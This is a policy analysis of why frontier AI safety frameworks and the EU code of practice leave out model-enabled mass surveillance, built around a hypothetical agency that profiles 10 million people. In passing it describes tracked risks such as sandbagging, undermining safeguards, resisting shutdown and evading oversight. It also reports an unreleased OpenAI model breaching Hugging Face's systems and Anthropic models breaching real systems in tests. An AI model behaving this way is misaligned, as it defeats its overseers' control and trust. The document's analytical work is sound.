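# Why surveillance and privacy risks are largely absent from frontier safety frameworks

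## What frontier safety frameworks do, and what counts as a surveillance risk

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names severe risks that its most capable models might create, sets thresholds for those risks, and states what it will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. A month later, shortly before hosting a summit on AI safety, the UK government described the same practice in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), including setting thresholds in advance and preparing to pause if the precautions for a threshold are not ready. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that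 first proposed these frameworks.

The frameworks began as voluntary promises and have since gained some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. OpenAI (2026) addresses that law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in a separate document, and keeps its original framework as the foundation. A given risk may therefore appear in any of several documents from the same company.

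The frameworks are also narrow on purpose. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) presents them as an extra layer of scrutiny on top of a company's wider risk policies. A risk missing from the framework can still appear in the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with a model. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

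### From a risk to a safeguard

Biological weapons are the easiest illustration, because nearly every developer names them and has worked out the steps in some detail.

The developer begins by choosing which risks to track. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company reserves the term Tracked Category for a capability that it measures at each covered release and for which it prepares safeguards. To qualify, the capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

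1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the model to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm amounts to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost, or with so little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
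5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can undo it.

A pathogen that an amateur makes with a model's help meets all five criteria fairly easily. OpenAI has a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It studies these threats and works on ways to measure them. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons.

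Other developers choose risks in roughly the same way, with some differences. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: the model adds something beyond existing tools, the harm is severe and large in scale, the path to it is credible, and the effects are fast or irreversible. It does not list measurability, and it sets the economic threshold at tens of billions of dollars rather than hundreds of billions. The Forum adds that governments in different countries generally acknowledge these risks, whereas cultural factors may shape how people see other AI risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figure and describes catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

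The next step is a threat model, which describes who might use the AI model to cause the harm, by what route, and where along that route the model would help. The Frontier Model Forum explains that analysts can start from a disaster, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how an AI model might contribute, or start from something the model does well and ask what a malicious person would do with it. They commission forecasts, consult specialists and run tabletop exercises. The resulting threat model should be quite specific. For example, one of Meta's scenarios, which METR reproduces, concerns small cells of people with low or moderate skill who gain the scientific and operational ability to do complex biological work.

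The developer uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, which describes a level of ability that triggers safeguards, further assessment or a halt. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the clearest account of how this is done. Google analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to take one. OpenAI has two levels for biology. A model is at the High level if it gives a novice with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is at the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process using connected equipment with no human intervention.

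Both levels depend on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what a person could already do without it. Developers measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares the novice with someone who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, compares a well-resourced team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Developers could stay below a threshold more easily if the baseline moved forward each year, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that a series of models could then each add a little uplift without crossing the threshold and together raise the risk substantially.

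The developer then tests the model. Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations and sets an alert level below the threshold, so that a model does not pass the threshold between full assessments. It also tries to give the model the extra software and computing time that a determined user would supply, because without them a model may look weaker than it is. Biological tests vary. METR reports that, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it automated some laboratory-related work, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

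In 2023 the UK government wanted tests based on observations so specific that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold, though it doubted that anyone could yet write such observations for every risk. Anthropic has moved away from that ideal. It states in its 2026 policy that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will be decisive, and it asks instead for a strong written argument that the risk is low. Not every framework contains the whole sequence, since METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve.

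If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards to stop outsiders from stealing it and customers from misusing it. At the High level for biology, OpenAI requires both kinds of safeguard before it releases the model outside the company. At the Critical level, its rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. Anthropic protects against weapons misuse with classifiers, which are separate filters that catch dangerous requests and answers. It exempts vetted users from the filters and pays outsiders who find a way around them. After adding safeguards, the developer judges how much risk remains and decides whether to go ahead.

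OpenAI applied its top level for the first time in September 2026, in cybersecurity rather than biology. The company announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards as a result. In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework after Astra came near the threshold.

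"Required" may be too strong a word for these measures, and how binding they are has varied. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit to doing the latter unilaterally. Google also considers whether other public models have similar abilities and few protections. Even so, tracked risks, unlike untracked ones, get a test before release and a decision that depends on the result.

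### Three kinds of privacy risk

People use "privacy risk" to mean at least three different problems with AI models, and a developer can handle one well while doing nothing about another.

Training-data leakage occurs when a model discloses personal data from its training set. Developers build these sets largely from web text, which contains names, addresses and phone numbers, and a user with the right prompt may be able to extract some of them. The people whose data is disclosed may never have heard of the developer. Developers can reduce leakage by filtering out personal data before training or by training the model not to repeat it.

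A developer's handling of its users' data is a more familiar issue, similar to the one email providers face. People type medical worries and confidential work into chatbots, which raises questions about how long the company keeps the text, whether it trains new models on it, and which employees can read it. The risk here is that the company will misuse its own customers' data.

Model-enabled surveillance is the use of a model to identify, profile or monitor people other than the user. The user supplies the personal data, which need not have been in the training set, and the model analyzes it. If a developer removed every phone number from its training data and deleted every conversation the same day, its model would be as useful as before to someone who pasted in a stranger's location history. The quick deletion might even help that user, because the developer would have less evidence from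 which to detect abuse.

Model-enabled surveillance is the risk missing from the debate about frontier safety frameworks. A company's data-retention rules and tests for leaked phone numbers address a different concern.

Model-enabled surveillance includes both targeting individuals and monitoring whole populations. For example, a man might give a chatbot his former partner's posts and photographs and ask where she is likely to be on Friday night. This is stalking, and it can end in her death, but he is watching one person, whom he chose before using the model. Mass surveillance monitors a whole population or large group without individual suspicion, and whoever conducts it uses the results to decide who deserves attention.

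A stalker's victim can, at least in principle, go to the police, but someone whom a state agency has profiled may not know it, and if she finds out, she has to complain to the same state. Even people the agency never singles out have a reason to keep quiet, because they cannot tell whether they are on a list. This does not make stalking a lesser wrong to its victim, but a safeguard designed around one victim and one obsessive user may entirely miss large-scale surveillance by a state.

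The definition has borderline cases because there is no agreed size at which a group counts as large. It clearly covers a programme that reads a whole city's messages and clearly excludes a warrant for one suspect's phone, but it is arguable whether it covers an employer that scores the private posts of all 300 of its staff.

### An agency with records on 10 million people

The rest of the argument refers to a hypothetical case that clearly fits the definition. A government agency has bought location and browsing records on 10 million people from commercial sellers. It uses an AI model to write a profile of each person and flag likely critics of the government.

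Broadly, the model has four tasks. It links records that appear to belong to the same person, such as a phone's movements and a browser's history. It infers traits such as religion, health or political opinion from the places each person goes and the pages they read. It summarises thousands of rows of data in a page that an official can read. Finally, it ranks the 10 million people by how likely they are to oppose the government, and the agency starts with those ranked highest.

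The agency already has the data, so it doesn't need to break into anything, but it has lacked the staff to analyse it. If an analyst needed an hour for each profile (a guess for illustration), 10 million profiles would take 5,000 people working 2,000 hours each for a year. An agency with fifty analysts would need a century. This shortage of staff has given people some protection, though nobody designed it to. A model that reads and writes at low cost could remove that protection, whereas it would save the stalker perhaps a weekend of work.

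The agency could also act on inaccurate profiles. A person with no interest in politics may end up near the top of the ranking because she lives beside a protest route, and she would have no obvious way to learn why.

If a developer treated this case as it treats biological weapons, it would write down who might do this and how, describe the level of ability at which a model makes a real difference, and measure each new model against that level. It would not release a model that reached that level without further safeguards. This work might be required by the developer's frontier safety framework, by a document it keeps for regulators, by its usage policy, or by none of them.

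## What developers' frameworks track

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all publish frontier safety frameworks, but none makes surveillance a tracked risk, meaning one for which the framework sets a threshold and requires assessment. Anthropic writes about two related subjects, the global balance of power and misuse by a developer's own staff, and the word "privacy" appears in a few places with other meanings. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, so one of the other eight frameworks may contain an exception.

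OpenAI has two rows in the table below, one for its Preparedness Framework and one for its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), a separate document on legal duties. The last row is the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) from xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot.

| Framework | Version and date | Tracked risks | Privacy, surveillance or concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
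| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | None among its Tracked or Research Categories |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; harmful manipulation (no tiers yet) | "Privacy" in the name of a security programme; damage to democratic processes, under manipulation |
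| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Personal privacy as a reason to redact reports; global balance of power; misuse by insiders |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | No mention of privacy or surveillance; a note on misuse by insiders |
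| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025 | Malicious use, chiefly weapons and cyberattack; loss of control | Personal information in training data; the private nature of most AI use |

Most mentions of privacy in the last column concern data that the developer itself holds, not customers who use AI to profile strangers. Anthropic lists personal privacy among its reasons for redacting published risk reports. OpenAI has an Information Security and Privacy Program, which protects model weights, training data and customer data. xAI discloses, in an appendix written for a separate California law, that its training data may incidentally include personal information. xAI also remarks that people mostly use AI in private, which makes abuse harder to catch because reports from outsiders are less useful than they are on a social network.

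The companies don't claim that their lists of risks are complete. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns", but it wants to keep its framework focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Google describes its framework as a complement to wider responsibility practices that deal with other risks, and OpenAI notes that its safety work also covers many harms that are not severe enough for its framework. None of the companies mentions surveillance when giving these reasons for a short framework. Surveillance may be among Anthropic's "other concerns", but readers have to check the usage policy to find out.

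### What the thresholds describe

All four companies set a threshold for biological or chemical weapons. Google and OpenAI base theirs on what a model could do without safeguards. Google's threshold is whether a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm at a severe scale. xAI instead limits how the finished product behaves. It worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to write a set of biology and chemistry questions, some harmless and some restricted, and it accepts a system for release if the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.

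Anthropic has a table with four thresholds:

1. Known weapons: AI that significantly helps people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
2. Novel weapons: AI that can replace the scarce expertise needed to invent such weapons, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.
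3. Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
4. Automated research: AI that can do the work of large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically speed it up, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

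For each threshold, Anthropic sets out its own plan and a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. For known weapons, it plans to maintain or improve its existing filters, vetted access and security. For novel weapons, it will also identify the most worrying routes to one and advise policymakers on how to detect them early. For misaligned AI, it promises regular reports on its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk.

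Cyberattack has no row of its own in this table, even though Anthropic had found evidence that its models breached real systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic can hardly think the danger trivial, so the absence of a risk such as surveillance from the table doesn't mean the company considers it minor.

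OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out, either by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. Google's threshold is less specific. A model reaches it by helping with high-impact attacks enough that the expected additional harm is severe. xAI judges that its models are worse at hacking than a human professional. For now, it relies on training and instructing them to refuse requests that show clear intent to commit crimes that could severely harm others.

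OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all track automated AI research as a risk. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. At the Critical level, AI research is fully automated. One sign of this would be producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months running. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Google has one level for a substantial acceleration of AI progress and a higher one for a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost.

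Faster research doesn't hurt anyone by itself, but OpenAI tracks it because it could bring new capabilities and risks faster than the company can identify and reduce them. Developers are therefore willing to track a capability whose harm is several steps away, which weakens the argument that the harms of surveillance are too indirect for a framework.

Loss of control is even more speculative. xAI admits that exact scenarios are hard to specify, and the threshold it sets is only very loosely connected to a catastrophe. It requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares the model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

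None of these categories covers the agency that has bought records on 10 million people. The agency has no interest in weapons. Safeguards against hacking might hinder a government that wanted a model to break into a million phones, but this agency paid for its data. Its model does what the officials ask, so nobody has lost control of it. Manipulation is the nearest category, since a government could use the profiles to decide which messages to send to whom. But the agency only wants a ranked list of names, and it could act on that list without changing anyone's mind.

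### Power, insiders and governments

The last row of Anthropic's table comes closest to covering surveillance. Its threshold for automated research covers fields where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", and Anthropic gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as examples. A country that automated its weapons research could gain a large advantage over its rivals. Mass surveillance, however, can shift power from citizens to whoever runs the system without much changing the balance between countries.

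Anthropic's examples for the one threshold that mentions power don't include intelligence or policing. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than energy, robotics and weapons research. Applying that reason to surveillance would be an outsider's inference.

In the same row, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would not get significant help in causing catastrophic harm. Internal tools often have fewer restrictions than products, so an employee may be able to get help that a customer can't. A developer would probably need an internal usage policy, with controls that bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". On a generous reading, the recommendation would hinder a CEO who wanted to use the company's best model to seize power. However, it is one of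 Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following alone.

Anthropic's own plan at this threshold includes what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It intends to log all critical work on AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or models. This monitoring by Anthropic is the closest the policy comes to describing surveillance.

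Google has also considered misuse by insiders and concluded that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now. Neither company's assessment of insider misuse covers the agency, because the agency is a customer.

Governments appear in these documents largely as partners. OpenAI draws on feedback from the US government when it assesses risks. Google aims to inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. xAI may reserve the full functionality of its models for a limited set of trusted parties, including government agencies.

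The frameworks also treat governments as possible adversaries. Google expects that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at cyberattack. Anthropic wants developers to show that even users backed by a top-tier state will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This wording could cover a government that is a paying customer, but only if the harm is catastrophic.

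The agency in the example is a customer that acts against people in its own country. Under xAI's tiered access, it might even qualify for more functionality than an ordinary user. xAI doesn't say what an agency has to do to qualify, or whether profiling critics would disqualify it.

### Second lists and provisional thresholds

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. One could argue that surveillance fails at least one of these tests, but OpenAI's Research Categories have a lower bar. A capability can qualify for them if OpenAI needs more research before it can measure the capability rigorously, or if the capability does no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards against a risk that OpenAI already tracks.

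Besides nuclear and radiological threats, the list contains four capabilities of the model itself:

- long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which is the ability to survive, gather resources and resist shutdown
- sandbagging, which means performing differently in a safety test than in real use
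- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people who oversee the model or by hiding flaws in safety code.

OpenAI commits to publishing summaries of its findings where it can, and it names a potential response for each area. If a model sandbags, for example, OpenAI will either find a testing method that overcomes the problem or use a conservatively high estimate of the model's true ability.

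Surveillance's absence from this second list is harder to explain. Difficulty of measurement can't be the whole reason, because it is one of the grounds for inclusion. OpenAI does require that a Research Category could "cause or contribute to severe harm", which it defines by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. It may have concluded that surveillance can't contribute to such harm, or it may never have considered the question. OpenAI also has discretion to leave out a capability that carries a real risk of severe harm, since it says only that it "may decide" to put one on either list.

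Google's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 Google added a different kind of lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe". It handles the two in similar ways, but also requires a safety case at critical levels, a structured argument that the risk has come down far enough.

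So far Google has tracked levels in two areas. A model reaches the weapons level when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm. The other area is stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out and use details of its own situation. A model reaches that level when Google can no longer rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically, including from its own internal use, and may start monitoring the model's written reasoning.

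A tracked level seems to suit a risk such as mass surveillance, whose harm could be serious without resembling a pandemic. Google gives no figure for "significant" or "severe", so the definition wouldn't obviously exclude it. Google expects it may add tracked levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops, and it continues to look for further areas of severe or significant risk, but it names no candidates. It says it chose the current areas because early research suggested they were the most likely sources of such harm.

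Developers have also set thresholds that they regard as provisional, so a risk can evidently enter a framework before it is well understood if the developer is worried enough about it. Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory, and OpenAI says the same of its tiers for loss of control, except those on self-improvement. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. The company later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. In 2024 it changed the threshold to a checkpoint, which prompts more testing but does not automatically bring in stricter safeguards.

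### Revisions since 2025

Developers revise these documents often, so the gap isn't simply left over from 2023. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. It added thresholds for automated AI research and for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. No entry in its change log concerns surveillance. The latest version mainly clarifies when Anthropic would consider AI research to have accelerated dramatically and changes some rules for its risk reports.

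OpenAI deliberately narrowed its focus in version 2 of its framework, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* describes as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The company split up the older Model Autonomy category, making self-improvement a tracked risk and moving long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the research list.

OpenAI is revising its framework again, as it announced in August 2026 when Astra was nearing the Critical threshold. Much of the current document dates from 2023. The Free Press Journal reported that the announcement followed an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the new measures were not solely a response to that incident. They include more monitoring throughout development, earlier work on alignment and security, tougher safeguards in the later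 stages of training, and more computing power for studying how models reason. Constantin estimated that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

All these measures concern OpenAI's control over its own models. None reported so far would add surveillance or any other risk to those the company tracks.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by mid-November 2026. When it placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September, it still linked to the 2025 framework. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safety practices that covers containing models during research, testing and monitoring them inside the company, and protecting against misuse after release. Until a new version of the framework appears, version 2 remains the text to judge OpenAI by, though the list of tracked risks could change at short notice.

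Meta has also replaced its Frontier AI Framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the Advanced AI Scaling Framework as a more rigorous successor. Meta applied the new framework to its model Muse Spark, which it tested before and after adding safeguards.

### Why the lists look alike

The companies borrow from one another, so these documents shouldn't be counted as independent judgments that surveillance doesn't belong in a framework. OpenAI says that Meta's earlier framework informed its five criteria and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Google refers readers to the UK government's guidance and to the work of METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum. xAI uses the Forum's practices for adversarial testing and a test of flattery that Anthropic introduced. If the earliest frameworks left surveillance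 out for some accidental reason, later ones could easily have copied the omission.

The Forum's June 2025 taxonomy gives a better reason than imitation, which is that governments generally acknowledge the risks it covers. Governments disagree about surveillance, and many practise it, so this reasoning might well explain why frameworks leave it out. But that is an inference, because the Forum presents the reasoning only as a general account of which risks suit a framework.

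The law now encourages the same focus. xAI wrote its framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and reproduces the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition requires a minimum amount of death, injury or property damage from a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An official who uses a model to profile citizens is supervising it, and profiling isn't one of the listed crimes. A developer can therefore comply with this part of the law without assessing surveillance.

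OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the term "systemic risk" for both catastrophic risks under the California law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act, and covers four areas: cyberattack, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It describes three tiers of capability for each area except manipulation. The top two tiers for cyberattack and weapons closely follow the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework, while the lowest covers help that is not much better than what is already publicly available. OpenAI treats its test results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and sometimes assumes that a model has crossed a threshold because it can't rule that out. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

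The threshold for severe harm is much lower in this document than in the Preparedness Framework, but it still refers to deaths and financial loss and does not cover surveillance. The level of the threshold is therefore probably not the only reason surveillance is excluded. The kind of harm OpenAI counts seems to matter too.

For manipulation, OpenAI believes that measures such as monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. It has not made a similar argument about surveillance, although it could, since a request to summarise one person's records looks harmless on its own but not when someone sends 10 million of them. The four areas OpenAI does cover are the same four that the EU's code of practice names for every company that signs its safety chapter.

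## How the EU code of practice treats privacy and fundamental rights

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the developers' own frameworks because it lists privacy as a possible large-scale risk from advanced models. But it does not include surveillance among the risks that every signatory must assess, and a company can consider privacy and decide that it isn't a large-scale risk without assessing it further.

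The code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance by other means. The European Commission published the final text in July 2025. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

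### A fixed list and an open search

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which it defines in three parts. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer, through companies that build products on the model, to their customers.

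Measure 2.1 of the code requires signatories to identify systemic risks in two ways. One is a fixed list of four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must assess all four for every model the chapter covers.

The other is an open search for further risks, which has three steps:

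1. "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic", starting from five types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole)
2. "analysing relevant characteristics of the risks compiled", such as their nature and their sources
3. "identifying, based on point (b), the systemic risks stemming from the model", where point (b) is the analysis in step 2.

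When compiling the list, the signatory must consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including past incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But the measure does not require the signatory to identify a fifth risk.

If the developer does find such a risk, it must treat the risk much like the other four. It must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and keep watching for it after release. Independent outside evaluators usually have to test the model too. The developer may release the model only if it has determined the risk is acceptable.

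The code gives developers more flexibility in deciding what is acceptable for risks outside its fixed list. For the four specified risks, a developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. For any other systemic risk, the developer can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. A company that can't devise a good capability threshold for surveillance could therefore still assess surveillance risk under the code.

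### Where privacy comes in

When signatories compile their list of possible risks, they "will draw upon" examples that include privacy and the protection of personal data, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, democratic processes and concentration of power. Several of these apply when an agency uses a model to profile 10 million people and flag likely critics of the government. The profiling invades people's privacy, gives them a reason to keep their opinions to themselves, and gives more power to those who control the list of critics.

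A signatory would struggle to claim that it could ignore privacy altogether, but it could interpret "privacy and the protection of personal data" as referring only to training-data leakage. It could then test whether its model leaks phone numbers and never assess whether the model could help someone monitor a population.

Another appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk, which are features of a model or its use. Alongside capabilities for weapons and hacking, Samwald and colleagues include capabilities "that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". They also include scalability, with high-volume data processing as an example. That describes the agency's use quite well, since it lacked the staff to read its records. But signatories only have to consider these sources when searching for risks, and don't have to set a threshold for any of them.

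Fundamental rights also appear in the rules on reporting serious incidents. Under Measure 9.3, a developer has to send the AI Office an initial report within a deadline that depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline after the developer becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
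| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer has to report once it reasonably suspects that its model led to the harm. It also has to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the press and social media. If a newspaper revealed that the agency had used a particular model and broken data protection law, the model's developer would probably have 15 days to report this, even if it had never assessed surveillance risks before release. But the developer would have nothing to report if the profiling was legal or nobody found out about it.

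### Whether the agency's use would qualify

Suppose that the agency belongs to an EU country and a developer has listed surveillance as a possible risk. The developer must then decide whether the risk is systemic. The code lists three essential characteristics of systemic risk, which restate the AI Act's definition, and six contributing ones.

The hardest condition to satisfy is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer could point out that computers have linked records and sorted lists for decades. If the agency could get nearly the same result from an older model, or from one that anyone can download, the risk isn't specific to the newest models. But the developer could also argue that the agency's task is harder than it looks, because the model has to infer political opinions from scattered traces 10 million times without a person checking each profile.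 A more capable model might make few enough mistakes for the agency to act on the list. The developer could settle this by comparing how well older and newer models do the task.

The wording slightly favours leaving surveillance out. One of the six contributing characteristics is that the risk increases with a model's capabilities. If that alone made a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities, there would be no need to list it separately. But the drafters also named capabilities that infringe fundamental rights as a source of systemic risk, so they presumably thought at least some risks of this kind could qualify.

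Harm to fundamental rights counts when assessing whether surveillance has a significant impact on the EU market. The ten million people the agency profiles outnumber the population of Austria. The conclusion would probably be different if the agency and the people it profiles were all outside Europe, because the AI Act is concerned with systemic risks at the level of the EU.

The remaining essential characteristic is that the impact can spread at scale across the value chain. A contractor could build a profiling product on the model and sell it to police forces and security services in a dozen countries, and the developer might not know who the final customers were. The developer might say that this is one customer misusing one product and that it could close the account, but it would be more natural to ask what the model makes possible in general.

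The six contributing characteristics mostly point towards including surveillance, though not all equally:

- Asymmetric impact: this clearly applies, since one agency can affect 10 million people.
- Capability-dependent: the risk probably increases as models make fewer mistakes and need less supervision, but the developer would need evidence.
- Reach-dependent: wider availability lets more agencies and contractors do the same thing, although a single customer is enough to cause serious harm.
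- High velocity: the model could write the profiles much faster than courts or journalists could respond, but the effects on public life might take years.
- Compounding or cascading: officials could use the ranking to decide whom to search, audit or refuse a job, and other people might stop protesting as a result.
- Difficult to reverse: the agency could delete the database, but other agencies may have copies, and deletion wouldn't undo an arrest.

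The code doesn't give these characteristics weights or state how many a risk needs. When in doubt, signatories have to interpret the appendix in good faith, considering the likelihood and severity of harm. A developer could easily justify including surveillance, but could also reasonably argue for leaving it out because older models can do the same work, as long as no one has measured the difference between older and newer models.

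### How the drafters arrived at four risks

Surveillance was never on the code's list of compulsory systemic risks. The independent experts who chaired the drafting groups made it optional in the first draft, which the European Commission released on 14 November 2024. That draft required signatories to treat six risks as systemic: cyberattack, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Signatories "may identify" others, such as "large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance".

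The chairs asked readers which risks they should add to the main list. They also asked how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, but asked no such question about surveillance.

A month later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reduced the compulsory list to five risks by merging automated AI research into loss of human oversight. "Privacy infringements and surveillance" moved to a separate list of additional risks. This was a small step up, because signatories would now commit to considering those risks, which had previously been optional.

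The chairs also explained how they had chosen the compulsory risks. Besides the legal definition and features such as speed and irreversibility, they used three practical considerations:

- coverage: major international frameworks and guidance sufficiently recognise the risk
- assessability: developers can meaningfully assess the risk, using methods that exist or that someone could reasonably develop
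- established practice: existing work by developers, scientists or others has shown that aspects of the risk can be assessed.

The chairs didn't explain which consideration, if any, had kept surveillance off the compulsory list. Established practice is a plausible candidate. Developers have worked mostly on risks that their own frameworks already track, so a risk missing from those frameworks is less likely to become compulsory. The EU list may therefore partly reflect the companies' earlier choices. The final code no longer includes these practical considerations among the characteristics of a systemic risk, but the compulsory list still omits surveillance.

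Discrimination, by contrast, was originally on the compulsory list. After the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, complained that covering only illegal discrimination was too narrow, partly because it was unclear how existing law applied to AI (CDT 2024). In the third draft, of 11 March 2025, the drafters made discrimination optional, along with privacy and other risks to fundamental rights.

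According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the code's drafters considered risks to privacy and other fundamental rights "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including data protection law and the EU's rules for online platforms. This is a stated reason for treating privacy differently from weapons or cyberattack, but it comes from the drafters and not from an AI developer. It also applies to fundamental rights in general, with no separate argument about surveillance.

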